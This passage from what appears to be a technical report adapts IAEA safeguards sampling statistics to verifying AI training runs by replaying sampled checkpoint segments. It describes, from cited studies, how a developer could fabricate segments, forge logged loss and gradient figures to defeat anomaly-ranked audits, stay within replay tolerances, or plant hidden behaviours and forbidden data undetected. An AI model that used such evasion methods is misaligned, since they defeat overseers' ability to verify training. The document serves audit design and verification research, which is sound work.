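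Much of that gap arises because assemblies come in whole numbers. Each assembly in the second class holds 3 kg, so an operator taking all 8 kg from that class must break into three, and the trimmed plan relies on there being a third to find. Taking 6 kg requires only two. The manual's formula leaves M/x as a fraction, 2.67 assemblies here, and so gives a sample of 172 assemblies in the second class instead of 159. The extra measurements are necessary for the proof to hold across both classes, though they look wasteful when one class is considered alone.

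The same algebra applies to strata at different plants. If inspectors size the sample at every plant for 8 kg, a state that takes 1 kg from each of eight plants runs about the same risk of detection as one that takes 8 kg from a single plant. This answers Cochran and Paine's objection that a state could collect its material from several places, at least for emptied containers. The same would be true of a developer who spread false segments over several training runs, if inspectors sized each run's sample for the whole goal quantity and counted a single false segment in any run as a detection.

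### What the formula takes for granted

The formula uses one value of x for the whole stratum, as if every item had the same content. Jaech and Donoho (1989), in *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous*, write that the contents generally vary to some extent. Both worked at the IAEA, and Jaech had helped write the 1982 manual. The variation favours the operator, who can choose the fullest containers to falsify.

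Suppose 100 cans hold 100 kg of plutonium, with 2 kg in each of 20 cans and 0.75 kg in each of the other 80. For a goal of 8 kg and β of 5 per cent, an inspector who uses the average of 1 kg would check 32 cans. An operator who empties four of the 2 kg cans then has a 21 per cent chance of escaping detection, about four times the intended risk. If the inspector instead treats the two sizes as separate strata, the formula gives 11 heavy cans and 20 light ones. This restores the intended 95 per cent chance of detection with 31 measurements, one fewer than before.

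Sorting items is harder when their contents vary continuously. Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017), in *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans*, treat each item's mass as random and assume the operator empties as few items as possible. The number of falsified items is then also random, as is the sample size the inspector needs. They therefore judge a plan by its expected sample size and expected detection probability.

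Segments of a training run have the same problem in a milder form. Later segments can contain more computation than earlier ones if the developer lengthens the texts in each batch or enlarges the batches partway through training. The log records these changes, so an inspector can sort the segments by amount of computation before drawing a sample.

A second assumption is that the inspector recognises every defect in the sample. The detection probability is then just the probability of selecting a defective item, as Krieger and colleagues point out. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026), on inspections for nuclear warheads in space, calculates the effect of missed defects. If inspectors check a fraction f of the objects and recognise a warhead with probability κ when they check one, each warhead goes undetected with probability 1 − κf. For small samples,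 the detection probability depends only on the product κf. Inspectors whose instrument recognises four defects in five therefore need a sample a quarter larger than they would with a perfect instrument.

A larger sample can't always make up for a weak test. If only one item is defective and the instrument has at most an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, checking every item doesn't raise that chance. Replay missed a falsification this way in one of *SciCheck*'s tests. A cheating scientist stopped training 35 steps into a 50-step segment and recorded the other 15 as if they had been run. The random draw picked that segment, but the replay passed it because the deviation fell within a loose tolerance.

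That segment was a partial defect, which the attribute formula does not cover. The formula also works only if the operator or developer could not predict the sample when writing the records. An operator who knew which 470 of the 12,000 containers the inspector would open could empty any of the others without risk of detection.

### Ten thousand segments

The formula can be applied to a training run by counting each segment as one unit. M/x is then the number of false segments the audit must be able to detect. Suppose the log divides a run into 10,000 segments and the parties accept a 5 per cent chance of a miss. To detect 100 false segments, the formula gives 10,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/100)) = 295.1, so the inspector replays 296. Detecting a single false segment would require replaying 9,500.

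| False segments to detect | Replays out of 10,000 | Replays out of 20,000 | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 | 19,000 | 95% |
| 10 | 2,589 | 5,178 | 26% |
| 100 | 296 | 591 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 60 | 0.3% |

The share in the last column is 1 − β^(1/D), which doesn't depend on the length of the run. With a fixed goal of 100 false segments, auditing a run of 20,000 segments takes 591 replays, compared with 296 for a run half as long. Training compute also doubles, so the audit still uses 3 per cent of it.

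If the goal is set as a percentage of the segments, a longer run needs hardly any more replays. One per cent of 20,000 segments is 200, and finding at least one of 200 false segments takes 298 replays, only two more than the shorter run needed. A goal of 1 per cent never takes more than 300 replays, however long the run. For the same reason, opinion pollsters don't need a larger sample in a larger country.

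Shavit's run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 314 chips a year, so checking 3 per cent of it takes about nine chip-years. For a run twice as large, the audit takes about 19 chip-years with the fixed goal and still about nine with the percentage goal. Detecting a single false segment in the original run would take almost 300 chip-years.

Using a percentage goal reduces the number of checks needed in a larger run, but this is justified only if the number of false segments needed to cause harm also grows with the size of the run. It may grow under a rule that limits the proportion of training spent on some method. But if 100 false segments are enough to give a model a forbidden ability, they are still enough in a run twice as long. An inspector who looks for 200 in the longer run needs fewer checks only because 200 false segments are easier to detect than 100.

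Raising confidence adds far fewer segments to the sample than setting a stricter goal. Cutting β from 5 per cent to 1 per cent raises the sample needed to detect 100 false segments from 296 to 451, an increase of about 50 per cent. Cutting the goal by the same factor of five, from 100 false segments to 20, raises the sample from 296 to 1,392 with β still at 5 per cent. Negotiators with a fixed budget for replays would do better to argue about the goal, M, than about whether 95 per cent confidence is enough.

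Saving checkpoints more often reduces the computation needed for replay without relaxing either number. The size of a drum depends on how the plant works, but a developer can choose how often to save a checkpoint. Suppose the developer saves twice as often, splitting the same run into 20,000 segments of half the length. A falsified stretch that filled 100 segments now fills 200. The inspector replays 298 short segments instead of 296 long ones, which takes about half the computation. This doesn't help against a violation that fits inside one short segment, since the inspector would still have to replay 95 per cent of the run.

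More frequent checkpoints take up more of the developer's storage and slow down training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of both effects in AFTUNE, a system that lets a client audit a cloud company that fine-tunes a model for them. AFTUNE divides training into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few steps, and the client has a random sample of blocks recomputed. For a model with 14 billion parameters, blocks of two layers and four steps slowed training by 28 per cent and took up 304 gigabytes per 2,048 training examples. Blocks of four layers and 16 steps slowed it by 11 per cent and took up 179 gigabytes. Some of the inspector's saving is therefore an added expense for the developer, and the parties to an agreement would have to decide who pays it.

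Jin and colleagues use the same hypergeometric formula as the IAEA, though apparently they didn't take it from there. In their example, an attacker tampers with 100 of 1,000 blocks, and a client who checks ten blocks catches this about 65 per cent of the time. They also conclude, as the manual does for drums, that the attacker does best by concentrating the tampering in as few blocks as possible.

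*SciCheck* derives a similar rule by considering the inspector's draws one at a time. If a share s of the segments is false, each draw has at most a 1 − s chance of picking a genuine one, so the chance that k draws all miss the false segments is at most (1 − s)^k. For a run that is 10 per cent fabricated, 29 replays give a 95 per cent chance of detection. The IAEA's formula gives 30 for a run of 10,000 segments.

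The framework's experiments tested the rule on networks of up to 500,000 parameters, which is tiny by current standards. A simulated cheat computed the first 90 per cent of each run and invented the rest, and the verifier replayed ten segments. Under the rule, at most 35 per cent of such runs should pass. Between 31 and 49 per cent did, depending on the type of network. In the worst group 22 of 45 passed, and in 21 of those the verifier had drawn no fabricated segments. With 45 runs per group, some excess over the prediction is not surprising. No run passed when half of it was fabricated. Ten replays had only a 1.5 to 12 per cent chance of detecting a single tampered segment, which would be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in the model.

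### Looking first where the log looks odd

So far, every segment in a stratum has had the same chance of selection. But a training log contains clues that a list of drums doesn't, and an inspector might use them to choose segments better. At each step the developer records the loss, which measures the model's error on that batch, and often the update norm, which measures how far the weights moved. Steps where either figure jumps may be worth checking.

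Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, tested this idea on fine-tuning that a client outsources to another company. The company seals its step records and checkpoints before the random draw. The auditor then scores each step by how far its change in loss and its update norm are from the run's medians. About 80 per cent of the sample comes from a stratum made up of the 15 per cent of steps with the highest scores, and the auditor draws the rest at random from all the steps not yet chosen. A high score alone does not prove falsification, so the auditor replays each chosen step.

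With ordinary uniform sampling, their formula is the hypergeometric one. Checking ten of 200 steps gives a 5.0 per cent chance of selecting a false step if there is one, 22.8 per cent if there are five and 40.9 per cent if there are ten. With the ranked stratum, the chance becomes

1 − [C(H − D_H, n_H) / C(H, n_H)] × [C(N − n_H − D, n_R) / C(N − n_H, n_R)]

H is the number of steps in the top stratum, D_H is how many of the D false steps are in it, n_H is the number of steps the auditor draws from it, and n_R is the number drawn from the rest. The first bracket is the chance that the draws from the top stratum miss every false step, and the second is the chance that the draws from the rest then do too.

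The chance of selecting a false step under ranked sampling depends on D_H, the number of false steps in the top-ranked stratum. Suppose five of 200 steps are false and the auditor samples ten, drawing eight from the 30 top-ranked steps and two from the other 192. Uniform sampling would have a 22.8 per cent chance of selecting at least one false step. Ranked sampling raises that chance to 64 per cent if three of the false steps are in the top stratum, but lowers it to 5 per cent if none are. This is because uniform sampling selects any given step with a probability of 5 per cent, while ranked sampling selects it with a probability of about 27 per cent if it is in the top stratum and only 1 per cent if it is not.

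The score picked out most of the enlarged updates but almost none of the skipped ones. In three runs with a seven-billion-parameter model, Xia and colleagues quadrupled the learning rate (the setting that controls how much each step changes the weights) at five of the 200 steps. Three of the five false steps in each run landed in the top stratum. In three more runs, they skipped the update at five steps, leaving the weights unchanged, and only one of those 15 false steps landed in the top stratum. This is probably because a quadrupled update is far above the median, while a skipped update has a size of zero, which is closer to the median.

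They then measured how this affects the time an audit takes. The run trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for 100 steps, with a checkpoint every five. For each kind of cheating, they calculated the smallest samples that would include a false step with at least 90 per cent probability, then timed audits of that size on an honest run.

| Falsification | False steps in the top stratum | Uniform sample | Ranked sample | Median audit time (uniform → ranked) | Change |
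|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate × 4 at 5 steps | 2 of 5 | 37 | 12 | 265 s → 135 s | −49% |
| Learning rate × 4 at 10 steps | 5 of 10 | 20 | 6 | 189 s → 63 s | −67% |
| Update skipped at 5 steps | 0 of 5 | 37 | 46 | 265 s → 365 s | +38% |

In the first case, two of the 15 steps in the top stratum are false. The auditor checks ten of the 15 and rarely needs the remaining draws. In the third case, the auditor checks all 15 and finds none false, which leaves 31 draws to find one of the five false steps among the other 85. The 15 wasted checks make the audit slower than it would have been without the scores.

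Audit time also doesn't fall in proportion to the sample. In the first case the sample shrinks by two thirds, but the audit takes half as long. To check a chosen step, the auditor must load a checkpoint and replay up to five steps, and sometimes an earlier stretch to confirm the previous loss. Checking every step of the 100-step run meant replaying 395 steps, because the program treated each step separately and repeated much of the work. In a separate test on the seven-billion-parameter model, the auditor drew ten of 100 steps and stopped at the eighth, where the company had reported an update norm of zero and the replay gave 0.085. The audit had by then taken 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training itself. Drawing whole segments between checkpoints, as the arithmetic above assumes, avoids most of the repetition.

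The savings in the table also depend on information that no auditor would have. Xia and colleagues found the right sample sizes by using the number of false steps and their places in the ranking. An auditor who took 12 samples to catch a changed learning rate would have little chance of detecting skipped updates.

A determined cheat would also manipulate the scores, since the company being audited records the loss and update norm itself. When Xia and colleagues replaced the figures at the false steps with smooth, ordinary-looking ones, all the false steps dropped out of the top stratum. For a 200-step run, the auditor then needed 92 samples for a 90 per cent chance of selecting a false step, compared with 74 under uniform sampling. The smoothed figures would fail a replay, but only if the auditor picked those steps.

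The game in the IAEA manual explains why this had to happen. In that game, the inspector's best sampling plan makes every kilogram equally risky to steal. A ranking that the developer can influence lets the developer choose which steps are much less risky to falsify. An auditor who wants to use the scores without giving up the guarantee can draw the full uniform sample first, then use any further replays on the steps that look odd. This takes more replays than uniform sampling alone, but a developer who falsifies the scores can then defeat only the extra checks.

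## Small falsifications and the use of several instruments

The attribute formula assumes that an operator empties each container it tampers with. The operator could instead take a little from many containers and hope that no single measurement shows the loss. In the IAEA manual's example of a store with 12,000 containers, each holding 20 kg of uranium, an operator could collect 1,500 kg by emptying 75 containers, by taking 4 kg from each of 375, or by taking 125 grams from every one.

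Inspectors sort defects by size because different sizes call for different measurements. A quick test exposes a *gross defect*. A *partial defect* can pass the quick test, but a careful measurement of the same item reveals it. A *bias defect* is too small to distinguish from ordinary measurement error in a single item, so inspectors can find it only by using the D statistic to combine the differences from many items. The 1982 manual calls the three sizes large, medium and small. The boundaries between them depend on the instruments, since a better scale turns some bias defects into partial ones.

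### A crude tester, an accurate tester and a cut-off

Under the manual, inspectors test many items with a crude method and a few with an accurate one. If an item should hold x kilograms, the manual assumes that the crude method detects every loss larger than γx (gamma times x) and no smaller loss. For an inspector who tips a container to feel its weight, the manual suggests a γ of 0.5. For an instrument that gives a reading, it suggests four times the relative standard deviation, which is the typical size of the random error as a fraction of the reading. A relative standard deviation of 5 per cent therefore gives a γ of 0.20.

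An operator who knows γ will take just under γx from each item, and must then falsify M/(γx) items to collect the goal quantity M. With that number in the attribute formula, the required sample of accurate measurements is

n = N(1 − β^(γx/M))

In the store of 12,000 containers, a γ of 0.20 means the operator can take up to 4 kg from each container unnoticed, so it has to falsify 375 of them. With β at 5 per cent, the formula gives 12,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/375)) = 95.48, which rounds up to 96 accurate measurements. Inspectors have to check 470 items with the crude tester, because an operator that empties containers completely needs to falsify only 75. Taking less from each container requires five times as many falsifications, so a random sample about a fifth as large has the same chance of including one. The smaller sample helps the inspectors because accurate measurements usually take more work.

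If inspectors are unsure of γ, the manual advises them to guess high. An overestimate implies fewer false items, and so gives a larger sample than necessary. When γ is very low, the formula can require very few accurate measurements. For the mixed-oxide store from the previous section, which has 360 containers each holding 0.375 kg of plutonium, a γ of 0.04 gives only three. An operator who took 4 per cent from every container would collect 5.4 kg, less than the goal of 8 kg, and would have to find the rest elsewhere.

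The operator gains nothing by mixing the two kinds of theft. Suppose it collects 600 kg by emptying 30 containers and 900 kg by taking 4 kg from each of 225 others. The 470 crude tests have a 30 per cent chance of missing all 30 empty containers, and the 96 accurate measurements have a 16 per cent chance of missing all 225 of the others. The chance of missing both is 4.95 per cent, just under the 5 per cent limit. In general, if the operator takes h kilograms through gross defects and g kilograms through medium ones, the inspectors miss everything with probability β^((h + g)/M), whichever strata the material comes from.

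This result requires the same β for every stratum and both testers. In the manual's example, an operator steals 60 per cent of the goal quantity. If β is 5 per cent everywhere, inspectors detect the theft with a probability of 83 per cent. If they have to accept a β of 50 per cent for one tester in one large stratum, the operator can steal the whole amount from that stratum, and the probability falls to 34 per cent.

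The accurate tester also has a limit. According to the manual, a discrepancy in one of this plant's 20 kg containers has to exceed 118 grams before measurement error becomes an implausible explanation. Taking 125 grams from every container in the store would just exceed that. But 1,500 kg is only 0.3 per cent of the 502,400 kg the plant holds across its seven strata, so an operator could remove that much by taking 60 grams from each 20 kg container and the same share of everything else. Neither tester could reliably detect a bias defect that small.

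### From a cut-off to a probability

Real instruments don't have a sharp cut-off. Random error pushes some readings up and others down, so an item short by exactly γx will pass about half the time. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) explains that the IAEA's current calculation replaces the cut-off with a probability.

The calculation assumes that a stratum has N items, each with a declared content of x, and that the operator takes the goal quantity M in equal parts from r of them. Each falsified item then lacks M/r, which is a fraction f = M/(xr) of its declared content. The inspector has up to three instruments and uses instrument m, which has a relative standard deviation of δₘ, on nₘ items.

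The inspector calls an item defective if the reading is more than three standard deviations below the declared value. The *identification probability*, Pₘ, is the chance that a falsified item fails this test once the inspector has selected it and measured it with instrument m:

Pₘ = 1 − Φ((3δₘ − f) / ((1 − f)δₘ))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The factor 1 − f appears because the model's error is proportional to the material actually present. If the missing fraction f equals 3δₘ, the identification probability is one half.

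The 1982 manual set the limit at four standard deviations instead of three. The three-deviation limit lets inspectors detect smaller losses but increases the false alarm probability, α. A correctly declared item fails the three-deviation test about once in 740 measurements, so an inspector who measures 44 such items has about a 6 per cent chance of flagging at least one.

The *selection probability* is the chance that exactly i of the r falsified items are among the n that the inspector measures:

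S(i) = C(r, i) × C(N − r, n − i) / C(N, n)

With several instruments, the same formula applies to each in turn, using the items left over from the previous draw. S(i₁, i₂, i₃) is then the chance that i₁ falsified items go to instrument 1, i₂ to instrument 2 and i₃ to instrument 3. The theft stays hidden only if every one of them passes, so the detection probability for a given r is

DP(r) = 1 − Σ S(i₁, i₂, i₃) × (1 − P₁)^i₁ × (1 − P₂)^i₂ × (1 − P₃)^i₃

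where the sum runs over all the ways the falsified items can fall among the three samples. The operator chooses r, so the IAEA takes the lowest value of DP(r) for any r between M/x (rounded up) and N. The curve can rise and fall several times as r grows, and analysts normally find its lowest point by calculating many values.

### Two, three or 500 cylinders

The paper applies this to an invented enrichment plant with realistic numbers. One stratum has 500 cylinders of enriched uranium, each containing 60 kg of uranium-235, and the goal quantity is 75 kg. Inspectors measure 25 cylinders with an instrument that has an error of 15 per cent, 12 with one that has an error of 2 per cent and 7 with one that has an error of 0.1 per cent. The formulas give these results for four possible thefts.

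| Falsified cylinders (r) | Missing from each | Identified by the 15% instrument | Identified by the 2% instrument | Identified by the 0.1% instrument | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.5 kg | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 16.8% |
| 3 | 25 kg | 35% | 100% | 100% | 15.8% |
| 25 | 3 kg | under 1% | 30% | 100% | 42% |
| 500 | 0.15 kg | under 1% | under 1% | 31% | 92.8% |

If two cylinders are falsified, measuring either one with any of the instruments is almost certain to reveal the falsification. The detection probability is therefore the chance that the 44 measured cylinders include at least one of the two, which is 1 − (456/500) × (455/499).

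If the operator falsifies three cylinders, each lacks 42 per cent of its content. The 15 per cent instrument identifies half the false items when 45 per cent is missing, but only about one in three at this slightly smaller shortfall. Its 25 measurements are therefore about as effective as nine perfect ones. The operator is slightly less likely to be caught than before, despite falsifying one more cylinder.

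If the operator takes 150 grams from each of the 500 cylinders, every cylinder the inspector measures will have been falsified. The most accurate instrument has a 31 per cent chance of detecting each falsification, so seven measurements will probably detect at least one. This is by far the riskiest of the four thefts for the operator.

The detection probability for this stratum is lowest when the operator takes material from three cylinders, which is just enough to bring each loss below what the crude instrument reliably detects. The same happens in the plant's stratum of natural uranium, where the probability is lowest, at 13.2 per cent, when the operator takes about a tenth of the contents of 13 or so cylinders. The instrument that the operator has to evade there has an error of 5 per cent.

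The 92.8 per cent for 500 cylinders also assumes that the seven accurate measurements have independent errors. If a faulty calibration shifted all seven by the same amount, they would tend to pass or fail together, and the detection probability would be closer to 31 per cent. *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, by Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, treats shared errors as the more cautious assumption. The choice between the two assumptions hardly affects the worst case here, because an inspector seldom selects more than one of three falsified cylinders.

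Lu and colleagues use three instruments, from the crudest to the most accurate, with a smaller sample at each step. Sanborn's *Multi-Level Attributes Sampling Schemes for Material Accountancy Verification* shows how to combine any number of instruments and still guarantee a chosen probability of detecting the goal quantity. The best mixture depends partly on cost. *SAMPLAN*, by Bevill, Binner and Norman, describes IAEA software that looks for the cheapest plan that meets a target, counting inspectors' time, shipping, laboratory work and disruption to the plant.

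### Why it can pay to steal from several strata

The plant in the example also has 700 cylinders of depleted uranium and 600 of natural uranium. An operator who takes a whole significant quantity from one stratum faces a detection probability of at least 13.2 per cent. To see whether a combination would be safer, Bevill and colleagues let the operator take an amount Mₛ from each stratum s and calculated

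1 − (1 − DP₁(M₁)) × (1 − DP₂(M₂)) × (1 − DP₃(M₃))

where DPₛ(Mₛ) is the worst case for taking that amount from that stratum. The lowest value they found was 11.2 per cent. The operator takes nearly all the uranium-235 from one enriched cylinder, which is 0.8 of a significant quantity, and gets the rest from depleted uranium.

The manual's proof that splitting doesn't help holds only if every stolen kilogram carries the same risk, but in the enrichment plant the risk varies. Taking 59.8 kg from a single enriched cylinder carries a risk of 44/500, or 8.8 per cent. Taking the last 15 kg, a fifth of the total, from the same stratum requires tampering with a second or third cylinder, which raises the risk to about 16 per cent, so it is safer to take it from another stratum.

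Inspectors can correct for whole containers by leaving M/x as a fraction when they set the sample sizes, as the manual does, but this doesn't solve the problem that partial defects create. Suppose two stores each have 100 drums of 20 kg, and inspectors measure 25 drums in each store with a scale that detects only losses of 1 kg or more. An operator who wants 150 kg from one store, in equal amounts per drum, has to take at least 1.5 kg from each drum used. The scale would detect any of these losses, so the operator does best to use only eight drums, which gives the inspectors a 91 per cent chance of catching the diversion. But if the operator took 75 kg from each store, at 0.75 kg per drum, the scale would detect none of the losses.

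The loss of protection also occurs when inspections are much more thorough. In the paper's second example, a plutonium plant with four strata, inspectors have at least a 90.8 per cent chance of detecting the theft of 8 kg from any one stratum. If the operator can spread the theft across strata, that minimum falls to 84.6 per cent. The true minimum may be lower, because the calculation tries only a limited set of amounts for each stratum and can miss the operator's best choice. Bevill and colleagues suggest moving measurements between strata to raise the minimum, or using the combined probability to set the sample sizes from the start.

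### Unequal losses

These calculations assume that the operator takes the same amount from each falsified item. In the store with the 1 kg scale, the operator could instead take just under 1 kg from each of 97 drums and about 18 kg from each of the other three. The total is still 150 kg, but only three drums can fail the test instead of eight, so the detection probability falls from 91 to 58 per cent.

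The IAEA and three American research institutions tested the equal-loss assumption by simulation in *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* (2021). The results suggested "significant complexity" in the performance of partial-defect measurements. The researchers also questioned the bell curve used to calculate the identification probability. They removed plates one at a time from research-reactor fuel elements, measured the enrichment with an HM-5 instrument, and fitted other curves to the instrument's measured performance. Inspectors can then base the identification probability on a test of the instrument instead of a nominal error.

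### A ladder of checks for training

An inspector auditing a training run could similarly check the records of every segment, run plausibility tests that need little compute on many, and replay a few. Baker and colleagues suggest such plausibility tests, and *SciCheck* combines statistical tests with replay, but the full three-step scheme is an inference from IAEA practice.

| Check | Segments covered | Could identify | Would miss |
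|---|---|---|---|
| Records | All | Segments that don't join up, data in the wrong order, a final model from another run | Invented results that are consistent on paper |
| Statistics of logged steps | All or many | Heavy tampering that shows in the logged figures | Light tampering, or figures copied from honest training |
| Full replay | A few | Skipped steps, swapped data or altered updates | Changes within the tolerance, and anything outside the sample |

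In a training run, a gross defect is a segment that the developer never computed. Skipping a third of a segment's steps is a partial defect. A bias defect might be a tiny push in a chosen direction, repeated in every segment.

The record checks take little computation. An inspector can compare cryptographic fingerprints to confirm that each segment starts from the previous segment's final weights, and that the last segment ends with the finished model. Without this check, a developer could submit segments from one run and the model from another. *SciCheck* recommends the check for that reason but does not implement it. Baker and colleagues also require the starting weights and the order of the data to be verifiably random, which leaves a developer less freedom to choose values that make a false record look right.

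For the statistical tests, *SciCheck* records at least 15 figures for each step and compares them with those from a run that the verifier has trained. Most of the figures describe the gradient, the list of numbers the optimizer uses to change each weight. One figure, the effective signal, is the square of the gradient numbers' average divided by the average of their squares. If a cheat reverses the sign of a random share s of the numbers, their average is multiplied by 1 − 2s and the effective signal by (1 − 2s)². Reversing 10 per cent of the signs leaves 64 per cent of the effective signal, and reversing 30 per cent leaves 16 per cent.

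*SciCheck* rejected a run if its effective signal was below 40 per cent of the verifier's. According to the formula, the test should start to detect tampering when 14 to 18 per cent of the signs are reversed, depending on the network. In the experiments, it caught every run with 30 or 50 per cent of the signs reversed. At 10 per cent, it caught 29 per cent of the runs on one type of network and none on the other two. The 14 to 18 per cent threshold separates heavy tampering from light, much as the manual's γ does.

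But γ describes a tester that inspectors operate themselves on a real container, whereas the statistical test relies on figures that the developer supplies. In a simulation where the developer stopped training early and filled the rest of the log with slightly altered copies of earlier figures, none of the statistical detectors worked. They ranked the fabricated run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56 per cent of the time, when guessing would achieve 50.

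This determines how many replays the ladder can save. Suppose a developer wants to falsify the equivalent of 100 whole segments out of 10,000. If a test that takes little compute reliably exposed any segment that was more than 20 per cent false, the developer would have to spread the falsification across at least 500 segments. The inspector could then replay 60 segments instead of 296 and still have a 95 per cent chance of selecting a false one. If the developer can forge the figures the test uses, it can go back to falsifying 100 whole segments, and the inspector again needs 296 replays. *SciCheck* proposes recomputing the figures for every replayed segment and comparing them with the submitted ones. That would expose forged figures in the replayed segments but not in the rest.

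The statistics also require the verifier to train a complete reference run for comparison, so verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as training the model again. Replaying ten segments took less than a second and a half. An inspector of a very large run could hardly train a second one, and would need tests that compare the run's steps with each other, as Xia and colleagues did when they looked for unusual changes in loss.

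Testing the finished model is another inexpensive check, but it can miss small manipulations. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) altered training so that an image classifier gave a wrong answer of their choice on ten selected images. All ten attacks succeeded, while the model's overall accuracy fell only from 93.14 to 93.06 per cent.

### What replay identified

Replay did much better in both studies. *SciCheck*'s ten replays caught every run with reversed signs, even at 10 per cent, and every run with corrupted training data. Both kinds of tampering affected all the segments, so any segment the verifier drew was false and detection depended only on identification.

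Su and colleagues tested subtler falsifications on language, image-recognition and image-generation models. Their system, OVIG, divides training into intervals and replays a random selection of them. It then compares the gradients at the replayed end of each interval with those at the recorded end, rather than comparing the weights directly. To set the allowed difference, they measured the differences between honest replays on ten types of processor and multiplied by three as a safety margin.

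For each test, the researchers falsified 200 of 1,000 intervals and replayed all 1,000. In different tests, the company doing the training left out a tenth of each batch, reused an old gradient, used lower precision than it had declared, or slightly changed the input data. For the language models, the change to the data was a single token (a word or part of one). OVIG identified every falsified interval and rejected no honest ones. Although these were partial defects at most, the differences found by replaying single steps were typically between 700 and two million times the limit.

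They also tested a cheat designed to stay within the limit. At each step, it added a small push towards a wrong answer on chosen inputs, as large as the check allowed. This changed 86 per cent of the chosen answers of a four-billion-parameter language model when there was no check, and none when the push was kept within OVIG's limit. The test ran for only 100 training steps, so it doesn't rule out a bias defect that builds up over a full run.

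The result depended heavily on how the inspector compared the two ends. Su and colleagues repeated the attack against a single tolerance for the distance between weights, like the one proof-of-learning uses. For the language model, this check stopped the attack when intervals were one step long. The attack changed 13 per cent of the chosen answers at 100 steps and all of them at 2,000. Differences that arise without cheating grow over longer intervals, so the inspector has to loosen the tolerance, which lets larger falsifications pass. OVIG's comparison of gradients still stopped every attack at 2,000 steps.

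Even a verifier that reliably identifies false intervals must first select them for replay. If a run of a million steps is divided into 500 intervals of 2,000 steps, replaying 5 per cent means replaying 25 intervals. With a committee of five verifiers, this adds 14.3 per cent to the computation, but if only one interval is false, the chance of selecting it is just 5 per cent. OVIG compensates by requiring the company to pay a deposit, which it loses if a replay fails. A government that expected a decisive advantage from a forbidden model might accept that loss.

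A developer who wants to train on 20,000 forbidden documents faces the same choice of r as the operator of the enrichment plant. In the earlier example, the developer put them all into one of 1,000 segments, which ten replays would almost certainly miss. It could instead put 20 among the 100,000 documents of every segment. Every replay would then cover a false segment, but the inspector would have to notice that one document in 5,000 was different. The result with a single changed token suggests that a replay might detect this, although in most of OVIG's tests the company trained only a small part of each model. Some number of false segments between one and 1,000 may be safer for the developer than either extreme. To find it, an inspector would need to measure how the identification probability falls as the false share of a segment shrinks, as the researchers did for the HM-5 by removing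 fuel plates.

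## Measurement error and the material balance

If an operator takes 60 grams of uranium from every 20 kg container, no single measurement can show the loss. Inspectors have to combine their measurements into one test of the total, which is variables sampling in its full sense.

### MUF, D and MUF−D

*Material unaccounted for* (MUF) comes from the operator's own figures. After each stocktaking, the operator calculates

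MUF = beginning inventory + receipts − shipments − ending inventory

The first three terms give the amount the plant should contain, and the last is the amount the operator found. In a store of sealed items, MUF should be zero, and the IAEA treats any other value as a problem to investigate. In a plant that handles powders and solutions, MUF is rarely exactly zero, because every term contains measurement error. It can be negative, which means the operator found more material than expected.

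An operator can keep MUF low by falsifying the books, for example by listing half-empty drums as full, which raises the recorded ending inventory. Inspectors look for this with the *D statistic*. In each stratum, they measure a random sample of items, average the differences between the operator's values and their own, and multiply that average by the number of items in the stratum. They then add the results across strata, using the same signs as in MUF (plus for beginning inventory and receipts, minus for shipments and ending inventory).

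The IAEA (1982) manual gives an example in which an operator steals 100 units from a plant that held 1,000 at the start of the year, and records the starting inventory as only 900. Fearing that the inspector will notice, the operator also understates the ending inventory, so that both gaps seem to come from an instrument that reads low. The example leaves out measurement error and assumes that the inspector measures everything.

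| | Operator's books | Inspector's measurement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning inventory | 900 | 1,000 | −100 |
| Receipts | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Shipments | 800 | 800 | 0 |
| Ending inventory | 560 | 600 | −40 |
| Balance | MUF = 40 | 100 | D = −60 |

Suppose 100 units are missing, and the operator has left 40 as an open shortfall and hidden 60 with false records. Material unaccounted for (MUF) is 40, and D, the operator's balance minus the inspector's, is −60. Each accounts for only part of the loss, but MUF−D is 40 − (−60), or 100. This works for any split because subtracting D from MUF cancels the operator's figures and leaves the inspector's own balance.

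The method fails if the inspector never sees the material. Had the operator removed the 100 units before the first inspection, the inspector would have counted 900 and found nothing wrong. The operator can also record a false discharge to waste, or a false loss to radioactive decay, to bring MUF to a value that looks harmless. The IAEA calls such entries "MUF tuners" and has to verify them separately.

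### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Burr, Bonner and colleagues, in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, write an inspector's measurement as a sum of three parts:

measured value = true value + S + R

R is the *random error*, which differs from one measurement to the next. S is the *systematic error*, which stays the same for a whole series of measurements, for instance until someone recalibrates the instrument. If the two have standard deviations σ_R and σ_S, the average of n measurements has a variance of

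σ_R²/n + σ_S²

Only the random part of the error shrinks as n grows. In the earlier store of 100 drums, random error scatters the differences by 0.2 kg. If a calibration error of typically 0.05 kg also affects all the drums, measuring 25 of them gives an average uncertain by 0.064 kg. Measuring all 100 reduces this to 0.054 kg, and measuring each drum many times would never bring it below 0.05 kg.

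Inspectors can reduce a systematic error only by measuring standards of known content or finding its cause. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes a case at Rokkasho, a large Japanese plant built to extract plutonium from spent fuel. The operator first measures the dissolved fuel in a particular tank, using the pressure of air bubbling through tubes to determine the liquid's level. During trials before start-up, air collected under sheaths around the tubes and distorted the readings. Repeating the measurement would have reproduced the error. The operator had to cut the sheaths away, at great cost.

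### False alarms against misses

Since an honest balance is rarely zero, inspectors need a threshold. They raise an alarm if the total exceeds k standard deviations, and Burr and colleagues put k between 2 and 3 in normal practice. A higher threshold lowers the false alarm probability α, but it also makes it easier for a real loss to pass. If σ is the standard deviation of the total and M is the amount missing, then

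detection probability = Φ(M/σ − k)

where Φ is again the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. An α of 5 per cent requires a k of 1.645, and an α of 1 per cent requires 2.33.

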